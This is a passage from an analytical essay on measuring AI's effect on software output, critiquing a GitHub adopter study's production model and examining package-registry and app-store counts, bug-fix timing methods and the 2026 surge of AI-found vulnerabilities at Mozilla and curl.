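| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not reported | 12% |

The decline isn't perfectly steady. Autocomplete raised repositories slightly more than pull requests, but the difference is within the margin of error. Autonomous agents raised pull requests more than commits, which makes sense because they open pull requests themselves.

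The 20% rise in releases for supervised agents averages very different results. Releases rose 29% among adopters of Claude Code, but only 1.3% for Copilot's supervised agent and 0.2% for Codex. They rose 38% among adopters of Copilot's autonomous agent, who make up about half the developers in the average. The study can't divide a release between a person and an agent, so it counts the whole 38% as an effect of supervised use. Nearly three quarters of the developers in the average had adopted an autonomous agent, so the 20% is better read as the effect of agents in general.

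### The production model

Demirer and colleagues explain the attenuation with a model in which the stages in the table form a chain, starting with lines and ending with releases. Each stage after the first combines the output of the stage below with effort at that stage, such as reviewing code or deciding what to include in a release. If AI speeds up only the first stage and effort at the others stays the same, the gain passes from one stage to the next according to this formula:

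Gₛ = [θ × Gₛ₋₁^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Gₛ is the factor by which output rises at stage s, and Gₛ₋₁ is the same factor for the stage below. The parameter θ measures how heavily a stage relies on the one below. If the stage below produces 1% more, this stage produces about θ% more.

The parameter σ measures substitutability, or how easily extra output from the stage below can make up for a lack of effort at the current stage. When σ is close to zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, so ten more pull requests add nothing if nobody has time to review them. When σ is above 1, more code can largely make up for less review.

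The researchers assumed that both parameters are the same at every stage and chose the values that best reproduce the autocomplete results. They used autocomplete because it helps only with writing lines of code, while agents help at several stages. The best fit was θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25, which gives ρ = −3.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Since 3.28⁻³ is about 0.028, the predicted factor for files is (0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.55, or a rise of about 55%, compared with a measured 51%. Putting 1.55 back into the formula gives a predicted rise of 30% for commits (measured 36%). Repeating the step gives 19% for pull requests (measured 11%), 13% for repositories (measured 14%) and 9% for releases (measured 10%).

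The five steps can be combined into one. If lines rise by a factor A, releases rise by

[1 − θ⁵ × (1 − A^ρ)]^(1/ρ).

With unlimited code, A^ρ falls to zero and releases rise by a factor of (1 − 0.75⁵)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.0945, or less than 9.5%. Doubling the number of lines would raise them by 8.1%. The measured rise of 10% has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, so a release count like this one couldn't distinguish twice as much code from unlimited code.

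### Agents and the later stages

For supervised agents, the model underpredicts the gain at every stage after the first. Starting from the 741% rise in lines of code, it predicts rises of 58% in files, 32% in commits, 20% in pull requests, 13% in repositories and 9% in releases. The measured gains are about two to three times as large. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents help directly with later stages. That is plausible, since agents assemble commits and pull requests, but the same gap would appear if the fitted values were wrong for agents.

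One way to test the fitted values is to predict releases from the measured gain in pull requests, since none of these tools is supposed to help after that stage. Averaged across all agents, pull requests rose 65%, which should raise releases by 21%, and the measured rise was 20%. For Claude Code, the predicted rise is 28% and the measured rise was 29%. But Codex users opened 62% more pull requests, which should have raised releases by about 21%, and their releases didn't rise at all. The standard error is 4.3 points, so the prediction for Codex was clearly wrong, and the close match for the average of all agents is partly luck.

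The order of the stages is also doubtful. The computer scientist Murat Demirbas (2026), reviewing the study in a blog post, objects that software isn't made on a conveyor belt and that one commit often changes fifty files. The later stages are even more doubtful, because a pull request usually changes an existing project. The number of repositories someone works on therefore shows how widely they spread their work, not how much their pull requests produce in total. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and they interpret its final output as the quality of the released software, although they fit it to a count of releases.

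Demirbas replaces the model with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − P) + P/S].

S is the speedup of the faster part, and P is that part's original share of the job. Demirbas treats commits as the faster part and releases as the whole job, and gets P ≈ 35% for autocomplete, 32% for supervised agents and 36% for all tools together. With P at 35%, releases would rise by at most 1/0.65 − 1, or about 54%, even if coding were instant. Demirbas finds 35% believable because developers commonly say they spend 20% to 40% of their week writing code.

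The agreement between the three values of P is weaker evidence than it looks, because the release figure behind the third is the sum of the other two release figures, with nothing added for autonomous agents. The autocomplete value is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for releases runs from about 2% to 18%, so P could be anywhere from 8% to 58%. Demirer and colleagues' parameters give a much lower ceiling of 20% for unlimited commits.

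### Wordy code and smaller commits

AI tools may produce more lines because they write wordier code. Demirer and colleagues reply that this could inflate lines and files but not commits, pull requests or releases, and that autocomplete users accept or reject each suggestion themselves. This reply works well enough for the conclusion about releases, since the predicted rise would fall only from 9.1% to 8.3% if half the extra lines from autocomplete were padding. But padding would exaggerate the drop in the gain from lines to files, which is the largest drop in the chain.

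Developers might also split the same work into more commits, which would exaggerate the drop from commits to releases, the one the researchers emphasise. The researchers argue that splitting would raise the counts at later stages and so hide attenuation, and that the average number of lines per commit didn't fall. But wordier code can keep that average from falling even when work is split. If a task that used to take one commit of 100 lines now takes an agent two commits of 200 lines each, both the number of commits and the lines per commit double for the same task.

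Randomised trials of autocomplete give no evidence that the gain shrinks between commits and pull requests. The 26% productivity gain that Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* is a rise in completed pull requests, while commits rose by only 14%. The GitHub study found a smaller rise in pull requests (11%) than in commits (36%). The trials' confidence intervals are wide (6% to 46% for pull requests and −6% to 33% for commits), so they don't show that pull requests rose more than commits.

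### What Docker and the busiest developers show

Docker is a more serious problem for the fitted model. Its gains shrink from 183% for lines to 12% for releases, much as autocomplete's do. Demirer and colleagues reply that the gains from Docker are much smaller at every stage than those from AI tools. This is true when Docker is compared with supervised agents, but its gains in files, pull requests and releases are larger than autocomplete's, and they fitted their model only to autocomplete.

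The gain may shrink between code and releases partly because each developer's output is measured against her own earlier average. Someone who averaged 20 lines a week and then adds one automatically generated file of 2,000 lines shows a rise of about 10,000% for that week. Releases can't jump that much, so starting any new project could raise lines by a far larger percentage than releases, with or without AI.

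The Docker result also casts doubt on the rise in releases. Subtracting Docker's 12.4% rise from the 20.3% rise for supervised agents leaves 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −3 to 18 if the two estimates are independent. As with commits, subtracting Docker's full rise may remove too much, especially since Docker can make releasing software easier. Still, the study's evidence that agents raise releases is much weaker than its evidence that they raise commits.

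The pattern also changes with how active developers were beforehand. Demirer and colleagues divided the people who adopted agents into tenths, separately for each measure:

| Earlier activity | Lines | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-lowest tenth | 1,985% | 381% | 146% | 54% |
| Fifth tenth | 220% | 91% | 86% | 35% |
| Eighth tenth | 52% | 36% | 36% | 17% |
| Ninth tenth | 14% | 25% | 26% | 10% |
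| Busiest tenth | −3% | 12% | 9% | −1% |

The researchers say the gain shrinks between written code and release at every level of activity. But in the ninth tenth, lines rose less than commits or pull requests, and the gain shrank only between pull requests and releases. Limits on extreme values may have lowered the estimates for the busiest groups, especially for lines. Because the tenths are drawn separately, a row doesn't describe exactly the same people. Even so, the drop from pull requests to releases appears in every row, which makes it more believable than the large drop from lines to files.

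### How the study counts releases

The release estimate excludes most developers. A percentage change from zero is undefined, so the study drops anyone without a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. For agents, that leaves about 14,100 of the 121,000 cases in the commit estimate, or 12%.

This leaves out people who publish their first release because of AI. Suppose 12 of 100 developers each publish a release every two weeks, or six a week in total. A 20% gain adds 1.2 releases a week. If AI also leads five of the other 88 to start publishing one release each every four weeks, they add another 1.25 a week. The true gain is then about 41%, but the study would still report 20%.

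For each week, the measure counts repositories with at least one release, rather than the releases themselves. It includes every repository the developer committed to in the past 12 weeks, whoever published the release. Mara's score therefore stays the same if her date package goes from one release a week to five, but doubles if she starts contributing to a second package that has always had weekly releases.

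Developers who adopted agents worked on 26% more repositories a week, which is enough to account for the whole 20% rise in releases. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups and time windows, but it suggests that the typical project may not have released more often than before. Checking this would require tracking projects instead of developers.

The estimate could also miss later gains because it stops at week 30. Commits jumped immediately after adoption, but releases rose gradually. For a project that publishes one large release a year, the estimate would miss much of the effect.

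### People can move to the bottleneck

The 9.5% ceiling assumes that effort at the later stages doesn't change. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would in practice shift their time, but they couldn't solve the model with that included. In the model, if effort at every later stage is multiplied by h, the maximum number of releases is too. Suppose AI saves Mara enough typing that she can put 20% more effort into every later stage. With unlimited code, her releases could then rise by 1.2 × 1.0945 − 1, or about 31%, even if AI did none of the review or release work.

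The data already include some of this shifting, because adopters had 20 to 30 weeks to change their habits and the researchers fitted the model to what happened. Larger changes take longer. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. If companies follow this advice, releases could rise without any improvement in the tools.

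Extra code from one stage can also reduce the output of the next, which the formula doesn't allow for. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) points out that more code means more to review, so work may take longer to reach users if the number of reviewers stays the same. Mara's maintainer may spend so long rejecting bad pull requests that the next release comes out late.

### Which stage to watch

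Under this model, faster coding barely changes release counts, so flat releases are poor evidence that AI isn't helping people write code. A large rise would be more informative. The table shows how far releases could rise if AI produced unlimited output up to a given stage while human effort at the later stages stayed the same. The right-hand column sets σ to 0.5 and refits θ to the autocomplete results, which gives θ ≈ 0.56 and a somewhat worse fit.

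| AI produces unlimited | Limit on the rise in releases, σ = 0.25 | Limit, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 9% | 6% |
| Files | 14% | 11% |
| Commits | 20% | 21% |
| Pull requests | 32% | 46% |
| Projects ready to release | 59% | 127% |

The limit for lines is low in both columns because autocomplete more than tripled lines while releases rose by only about a tenth. The limits for later stages depend much more on the choice of σ. A 15% rise in adopters' releases would therefore suggest that AI is doing more than writing lines, but only a rise of perhaps a third to a half would suggest that AI has gone beyond pull requests into review and release work. The measured rise of 20% is below that range, even before allowing for Docker.

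People can also shift their own effort to reviewing and releasing code, so an analyst who sees a large rise should check who is doing that work. GitHub records which accounts approved and merged a pull request and which account published the release. If releases double while the same few maintainers still approve everything, they may be spending more time on review. If agents' accounts now give most of the approvals, AI is probably doing some of the review. However, if a maintainer has an agent review the code and then approves it from her own account, GitHub will show only her approval.

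## Counting new packages, releases and apps

Adopter studies measure percentage changes, so they leave out people who publish their first piece of software because of AI. Package registries and app stores list releases by everyone, including newcomers. Sceptics have also looked there for the extra software that AI ought to be producing.

### The missing-software argument

In September 2025, the programmer Mike Judge asked, "where is the flood of shovelware?" Shovelware is cheap software turned out in bulk. He argued that if so many developers had become extraordinarily productive, there should be a surge of new games, websites and phone apps, but his figures didn't show one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, has made a similar argument. He wrote that a large effect should leave visible traces, and the traces he saw suggested modest improvements.

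Searls (2025) replied in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when, in Searls's view, the tools became good.

The argument also assumes that people want more software and will make more of it when it gets cheaper. One simple way to express this is

software published after AI / software published before = (productivity gain)^ε,

where ε measures how strongly output responds to a fall in cost. If productivity doubles and ε is 1, programmers publish twice as much. If ε is 0.3, they publish only 23% more (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23) and spend 38% less time on it. Mara's date package already reads dates, and its users wouldn't want twice as many releases if she became twice as fast. She might just finish by lunchtime. Missing software is therefore good evidence against a large uplift only where people want more software and would publish it.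 A tool that a company builds for its own accountants never reaches a registry.

### Python packages before 2026

*So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026), published on 12 March by the AI company Answer.AI, found no obvious change in the number of new packages on PyPI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. There were some spikes, which Gallagher and Dimmendaal attribute to floods of spam and malware.

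Anyone can upload a trivial package, so Gallagher and Dimmendaal also looked at packages that people use, taking the 15,000 most downloaded in December 2025. They grouped these by the year each first appeared and found the median number of releases, excluding test versions, in a package's first 12 months. The median was 6 for packages from 2014, 10 for those from 2019, and 13 for those that appeared after ChatGPT was released. The rise began too early for AI to have started it, and they suggest that automated build tools such as GitHub Actions may be responsible. Packages also get fewer releases as they age, and this pattern had not changed.

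How the packages were chosen could account for some of the rise. A package from 2014 had 11 years to become one of the 15,000 most downloaded, while one from 2024 had two years at most. Packages that become popular that quickly probably have unusually active developers, so the newer groups would show more first-year releases even if programmers in general had not sped up. Choosing each group's most downloaded packages as of the end of its first year would avoid this.

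The study found a much larger difference when it separated packages about AI from the rest. GPT-5.2, a language model, sorted the packages by their descriptions, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 93 of 100 packages. Packages about AI that appeared in 2023 had a median of 20 releases in their first year, almost twice as many as the others. Among the more popular half of the 15,000, those about AI reached 21 to 26, while the others stayed at about 10.

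This could also explain much of the overall rise since 2019. AI packages made up 13% of the 2021 group (185 of 1,396) and 37% of the 2024 group (423 of 1,150). If AI packages averaged 20 first-year releases in both groups and the others averaged 10, the overall average would rise from 11.3 to 13.7 just because there were more AI packages. Medians can't be combined this way, so the example is only a rough guide.

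Gallagher and Dimmendaal offer two explanations for the difference. People who build AI tools may be better at using them, or investors may be paying for more work on AI packages. They think skill can't be the whole explanation, because it should have helped less popular AI packages just as much. But the best users of AI may also write the most popular packages, and frequent updates may help make a package popular. Another possible explanation is that a package that connects programs to language models needs a new release whenever an AI company changes its models or how programs reach them, which AI companies do often.

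The study was also early. Its data ended in January 2026, and a package's first-year releases can't be counted until that year is over, so most of the first years it measured ended before the stronger agents of late 2025 came out.

### The rise in 2026

In April, Gallagher and Dimmendaal added a note that more than 25,000 packages had appeared on PyPI in March 2026, nearly double the figure for March 2025. One month is weak evidence because monthly counts vary widely. PyPI's safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, said that 8,000 to 24,000 new projects appear each month (Hopper, 2026, *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*).

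PyPI's home page shows running totals of projects, releases and accounts, so dated copies of it give a longer series. The table uses copies from 8 April 2025, 27 May 2025, 3 July 2026, 30 October 2026 and 25 November 2026.

| Net increase per day | Projects | Releases | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to May 2025 | 340 | 3,900 | 100 |
| May 2025 to July 2026 | 500 | 5,100 | 380 |
| July to October 2026 | 720 | 8,300 | 460 |
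| November 2026 | 480 | 6,000 | 280 |

These are net figures, because a deleted project drops out of the total. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a joint statement by the organisations behind the main registries, reports that people created 130,000 packages on PyPI in 2025 and nearly 900 a day in early 2026. If the number of projects grew at about the 2025 rate until December, the home page's total must have risen by roughly 700 a day in the first half of 2026. The difference could be packages that PyPI or their authors removed, or the 900 may reflect an unusually busy period.

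Net growth about doubled between spring 2025 and summer 2026, so the rise isn't just spam that PyPI caught and deleted, though some of it may be spam PyPI hadn't caught yet. Growth slowed in November but was still about 40% faster than in spring 2025. Removing 6,200 spam projects in those 26 days would have been enough to cause the whole slowdown. PyPI's blog also reports new checks on uploaded files and a ban on disposable email addresses, either of which could have kept some publishers out.

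The growth in accounts suggests that newcomers contributed to the rise in new packages. The number of accounts grew more than four times as fast in summer 2026 as in spring 2025, while the number of projects grew about twice as fast. Many accounts never publish anything, so these figures don't show how many of the new packages came from new people. Splitting new packages by whether the account had published before would show that.

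A lot of the new software is for use with AI. In March 2026, piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) counted 13,420 packages with "mcp" in their names, which usually stands for Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting AI systems to other software introduced in late 2024. That is about a tenth of the number of packages created on PyPI in 2025. AI is creating demand for these packages as well as helping to meet it, and a count of packages can't separate the two effects.

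### Are existing packages getting more releases?

The number of new releases could rise because there are more packages or because each package gets more releases. Dividing PyPI's net new releases by its number of projects gives a crude rate of 2.2 releases per project per year in spring 2025, 3.4 from July to October 2026, and 2.3 in November. The large increase over spring 2025 had therefore almost disappeared by November. If AI had permanently increased how often programmers release new versions, the rate should have stayed high.

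Averages like these are easy to distort, so a median is safer, as it is for commits. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026), a post by the developer of a malware detector, reports that a package called esdd-client published 392 versions on 4 March 2026 and 389 the day before. At about 5,100 releases a day, that one package would account for nearly 8% of a day's total. The post also finds that weekly releases had risen 30% since 2025, and attributes this to AI without testing other explanations.

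Package registry rules can also change the figures. An announcement quoted by Willison in July 2026 says that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. A maintainer who wants to add a file for a new version of Python may therefore have to publish a new release, even if the code is the same. The rule was still new in the summer, when release cadence was high, so it may have caused a burst of such releases. But it can't have permanently raised cadence by much, since the November figure was close to that of spring 2025.

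### Rust packages

The number of packages for the Rust programming language, called crates, has grown even faster. In *Wild growth of crates (lib.rs website)*, a forum discussion from 2026, the maintainer of the crate catalogue Lib.rs said that people were publishing 25,000 crates a month and that nearly a third of all crates were less than six months old. An older copy of Lib.rs' *Growth of the crates.io registry*, from about mid-2024, lists 3,831 crates less than a month old. The number of new crates per month would therefore have risen 6.5-fold, unless the 25,000 includes new versions of existing crates.

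The share of young crates avoids this uncertainty. In the older copy, 12% of crates were less than six months old in mid-2024. Ignoring deletions, this means the catalogue had grown by about 14% in half a year, compared with nearly 50% in the more recent half-year. Rust's user growth before agents arrived was much too slow to explain the change. The number of people and teams with a crate was growing by 30% a year in 2024.

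Many of these crates may never get a second release, but this was also common before agents. About 31% of crates in mid-2024 had only one release, as did 29% of the Python packages that piwheels counted in March 2026. An analyst who found that 30% of new packages were abandoned after one version would need to check the earlier rate before attributing this to AI.

### App stores

Demirer and colleagues also counted new software in four stores. They used repeated snapshots to record when each app first appeared, because apps can disappear from a store. They excluded apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled on a device.

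| Store | New titles a month earlier | New titles a month in 2026 | Share with very little early use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | 79%, rising to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Small rise |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | 18%, rising to 31% |
| SourceForge | No acceleration | No acceleration | Not reported |

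"Very little early use" means fewer than 10 ratings in the first three months on Apple's store, fewer than 100 downloads on Google Play, and fewer than 10 downloads for Chrome extensions.

Apple's store shows the clearest rise, which began in 2025 and accelerated in 2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps had been falling from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020, then stopped falling and recovered modestly. Google also removes more apps than the other stores, which makes its figures harder to interpret. Chrome extensions were already increasing in 2024, before agents were common. They are small programs, and Demirer and colleagues suggest that autocomplete may have been enough to help people write more of them.

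SourceForge is an old site for desktop software. Its flat count could mean that its developers use AI less, as the researchers suggest, or that people starting new projects go elsewhere. This makes SourceForge a weak comparison group for the other stores.

The rise in apps on Apple's store is much larger than the 20% rise in releases among developers who adopted agents. This is most likely because many of the extra apps come from people who hadn't published one before, not from experienced programmers getting faster.

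### Who uses the new apps

The number of new apps has grown, but their total early use has not. Demirer and colleagues added up the early use of all apps released each month, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on Google's and Chrome's. The total was roughly flat for Apple and Google. For Chrome it fell quickly, as it had before agents arrived.

They conclude that the extra apps aren't serving many small groups of users, because that would have raised the total. They also rule out that people switched to new apps that suited them better, because the share of apps with almost no users went up.

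Both conclusions are less firm than presented. Suppose new apps on Apple's store doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number with at least 10 ratings would still rise, from 8,400 to 11,200. Only 7% of the extra apps would have reached 10 ratings, which is a poor result, but users would have 2,800 more apps that somebody wanted. With the same fall in share, the number reaching 10 ratings would drop only if the number of new apps grew by less than 50%.

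The total number of ratings can also hide small successes, because a few hits can collect most of the ratings in a month. If 40,000 apps received a million ratings between them, another 40,000 with three ratings each would add 12%, which would be easy to miss if the number of hits varied from month to month. The flat total is therefore good evidence against a surge in popular new apps, but much weaker evidence against a modest gain from niche ones. An app someone builds to track their own medication may be very useful to them even if nobody else uses it.

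### Low quality or crowded stores?

Demirer and colleagues give two possible reasons why use didn't rise with the number of apps. The extra apps may be worse, perhaps because AI makes it easy to publish an idea that wouldn't have justified months of work, or because nobody tests and polishes the result. Or the apps may be as good as before but harder to find, since people don't spend more time looking through search results when there are more apps. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right, and their data end so soon after agents spread that some apps may need more time to gain users.

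Developers who were publishing before 2025 could help show whether crowding or low quality explains the drop in early users. If crowding is the problem, these developers' new apps should also get fewer early users, especially in categories where the number of apps has grown most. If low quality is the problem, the drop should occur mainly among new developers, whose apps should do worse even with the same exposure. Outsiders could attempt the first test with public ratings, but the second would require stores to share how often they showed each app.

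Crowding may not be the only cause of the change in the Chrome figures. A developer could get ten downloads in three months by sending a link to friends and colleagues. The share of extensions that fall short of that rose from 18% to 31%, and a good part of the increase is probably extensions that nobody tried to promote, either because they were poor or because their developers made them for themselves.

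### Cleaning the counts

A raw count of new packages mixes useful software with spam, abandoned experiments and duplicates. One remedy is to count only packages that are still listed three months after they first appeared. The waiting time has to be the same for every month, or older months will have lost more packages than recent ones. The effect can be large, as Hopper reports that PyPI holds about 36 terabytes of live files and another 36 terabytes left over from deleted releases and abandoned uploads.

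Automatic spam filters can make the measured growth in genuine software too low. The developer who found esdd-client's hundreds of versions says that many recent AI-written packages trigger false alarms in his malware detector because they use risky commands unnecessarily. A filter like that would remove legitimate packages along with the malware, and it would remove more of them as AI-written code spread.

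Other signs of quality have become less reliable. The Lib.rs maintainer explains that tests, documentation and a lot of code used to show that someone cared about a project, and that it was once hard to publish 20 crates with original code and believable documentation. An agent can now produce all of these quickly, so a ranking based on them will tend to favor AI-written packages.

Use by other people is harder to fake. One participant in the same discussion proposed starting with well-known applications and counting the crates they depend on, since their developers have presumably checked that those crates work. Others objected that mature projects rarely add new components, so this method would favour crates that are already popular. Comparing how many dependants each package had at the same age partly solves this. The count should leave out dependants with the same owner, because someone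 who publishes 20 packages at once can make them all depend on each other.

The following invented figures show how much the choice of filter can matter.

| Packages created in one month | Year 1 | Year 2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12,500 | 25,000 | 100% |
| Still listed after three months | 10,000 | 18,000 | 80% |
| With a second release by then | 4,000 | 5,000 | 25% |
| With a dependant owned by someone else | 500 | 520 | 4% |

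Someone could cite the top row as evidence for an AI speedup or the bottom row as evidence against it. The bottom row comes closer to counting useful software, but it covers few packages and misses finished programs, which developers don't normally build into other software. It is best to choose the filters before looking at the results and to publish every row.

Download counts also cover finished programs, but they are inaccurate and their totals grow quickly. Rust downloads were doubling every year in 2024, so a fixed threshold, such as 1,000 downloads a month, would get easier to pass each year. Using each package's share of all downloads avoids this problem.

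AI may also reduce demand for published packages. The Lib.rs maintainer points out that a programmer who could install an unreviewed AI-written crate could just as easily ask an agent to write a new one. If many programmers do this, software will take less work to make, but new packages will gain few users and registry data will reflect little of the benefit.

This makes it hard to know how much software to expect from a given uplift, but comparing packages can help. Mara's date package may get releases no more often than before because it has nothing left to add. If packages with long lists of popular feature requests also get releases at their old pace, and the requests stay open, a lack of demand can't be the reason. Either their maintainers have gained little time from AI or they are spending the time they gained on something else.

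## Reading bug-fix times and code quality

If AI saves maintainers time, they could use it to fix bugs sooner. Outsiders can check this from the dates on public bug reports. But a bug passes through several stages between the report and the fixed version, and AI may speed up one stage without shortening the total wait.

### The stages of a fix

Suppose a user reports another fault in Mara's date package on 1 March, and the maintainer replies the next day. Mara opens a pull request on 7 March, the maintainer merges it and closes the report on 9 March, and the version with the fix comes out on 30 March. The time to first reply is one day, the time from opening the pull request to merging it is two days, the time to close is eight days, and the time to a released fix is 29 days. If an agent had written the fix on 1 March, the merge might have come a week earlier, but users would still have waited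 until 30 March.

The curl project shows which parts of fixing a bug take time. curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. The project receives reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. According to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), by curl's founder Daniel Stenberg, someone replied to a report within an hour on average, and assessing it took anything from hours to several days. His slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) still put assessment at hours to days, and add that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. An AI that wrote every fix instantly would therefore save curl little time.

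Each of these times can also change when nobody is working faster. A review bot may reply within seconds, so the time to first reply should exclude bots. The time to merge may fall because agents get easier tasks or because reviewers check less carefully. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, and found that those by agents were merged slightly sooner. In a random pair with one from each group, the agent's is quicker about 57% of the time, ignoring ties. The comparison leaves out pull requests that reviewers rejected or hadn't yet dealt with.

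The time to close reports can fall sharply when a project changes its rules. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announced that from 26 October people should report minor vulnerabilities on GitHub instead of HackerOne, the private reporting service that curl had been using. The team closes any that still arrive on HackerOne and asks the sender to resubmit them. The HackerOne data alone would therefore show reports closing quickly, even though nobody had fixed the bugs.

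The release schedule also affects how long fixes wait to be released. In his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, for 18 September 2026, Stenberg explains that curl shortened a release cycle from the usual eight weeks to six because 20 vulnerabilities were waiting for publication. For fixes merged at random times in a cycle, that cuts the average wait from four weeks to three.

curl's move to GitHub does help outsiders in one way. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) describes a label that maintainers put on each suspected vulnerability and remove once they have assessed it. GitHub logs when labels change, so an analyst can now time the assessment separately from the fix.

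### Bugs that are still open

The usual way to report bug-fix latency is to average the fix times of closed bugs, which is badly misleading when many bugs are still open. If a project has ten bug reports, for example, four might have closed after 2, 4, 6 and 10 days, an average of 5.5 days, while the other six are still open after 3, 8, 20, 30, 30 and 40 days. Four of the ten bugs have already waited at least 20 days, so 5.5 days is unlikely to be the typical wait.

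A survival curve, a method that medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, includes the open bugs for as long as anyone has observed them. The share of bugs still open after t days is

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), multiplied over every closing time tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of bugs that closed at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number known to be open just before that age.

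| Age in days | Known to be open just before | Closed | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 79% |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 54% |

Only eight bugs count at day 4, because one closed on day 2 and another is three days old. An estimated 54% of bugs take more than ten days to fix. The median fix time is still unknown, because the estimated share of bugs still open hasn't fallen to 50%.

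Averaging the fix times of closed bugs can also create a false speedup. If the data end in early December, a closed bug reported in November can't have taken more than about five weeks to fix, while one reported in January could have taken eleven months. The average by month of report will therefore fall towards the present even if nothing has changed. Averaging by month of closing has the opposite flaw, since a team that used agents to clear five-year-old reports would seem to have slowed down.

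Even researchers who use survival curves can still make this error. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study how long company projects take to commit instructions for AI tools, and counts projects that never did so as still waiting. It then describes the next step, adding reusable agents or commands, as fairly fast, with a median of 154 days. But that median covers only 18 projects, and 83% of the projects with any AI files had stopped at one level, so the wait for a typical project could be far longer.

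A survival curve assumes that bugs still open at the end of the data are no harder to fix than other bugs that have reached the same age. Duplicates and mistaken reports will never be fixed, so they need separate treatment. The best plot shows the shares of reports fixed, dismissed and still open at each age.

### Faster fixing, longer waits

Even a correct measure of waiting time doesn't show how fast people work, because it also depends on how many bugs arrive. Take a project that receives 100 bug reports a month, fixes 100, and has a steady backlog of 50. If the maintainers work through them in order, each bug waits 50/100 of a month, or 15 days. Then AI tools raise the number of reports to 200 a month and the number of fixes to 160. Fixing is 60% faster, but the backlog grows by 40 a month. After t months, a new bug will wait

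(50 + 40t) / 160 months.

| Time since the change | Backlog | Wait for a new bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 9 days |
| 1 month | 90 | 17 days |
| 6 months | 290 | 54 days |
| 12 months | 530 | 99 days |

The wait falls at first, rises above its original level after about three weeks, and is more than six times that level after a year. An analyst could report a speedup or a slowdown depending on when the data end.

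The order in which maintainers fix bugs matters as much. If they always take the newest report first, they fix 160 of each month's 200 bugs within days and never get to the other 40. The average fix time for closed bugs then stays at a few days, while the survival curve levels off with 20% of bugs still open.

The rise from 100 fixes to 160 may not be uplift either. Before the change, the project fixed every bug it received, so it may always have had time to fix 160. Telling the difference would require knowing how many hours the maintainers spent, which no public record contains. Plotting reports, fixes and the backlog together at least shows whether the project was keeping up.

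### The surge in AI-found vulnerabilities

Several large projects went through something like this in 2026. Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025, according to a chart Willison describes. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found 271 of April's bugs, 180 of them high-severity. The remaining 152 are still seven times the 2025 monthly average. Other AI models may have found some of them, since Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says it used several.

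A Mozilla engineer told TechRadar that there were "almost no false positives" among these findings. Mozilla's system has the model write a test case for each suspected bug and then runs the test, which probably filters out most errors before a person has to look.

Mozilla's totals are strong evidence that AI sped up finding bugs, but weaker evidence that it sped up fixing them, because they don't include the time from report to fix or the hours worked. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* quotes Mozilla as saying that its team had been working "around the clock" since February. Some of the bugs were 15 to 20 years old. A first scan by a better tool finds faults that have built up over decades, so the monthly total could drop sharply once Mozilla has fixed them.

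The quality of reports to curl changed abruptly. The project received three or four a week in September 2025, and so many AI-written ones were worthless that it stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. By April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, nearly all with help from AI, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the surge in bad reports (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). The project was receiving more than one report a day by May (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026) and about ten a day for several days in October (*Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026).

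In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects sent curl 45 findings at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The valid share is therefore 11% counting only vulnerabilities, or 91% counting ordinary bugs too. Earlier in the year, about 43% of reports were ordinary bugs. curl was also raising its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the confirmed share even if the reports are just as good.

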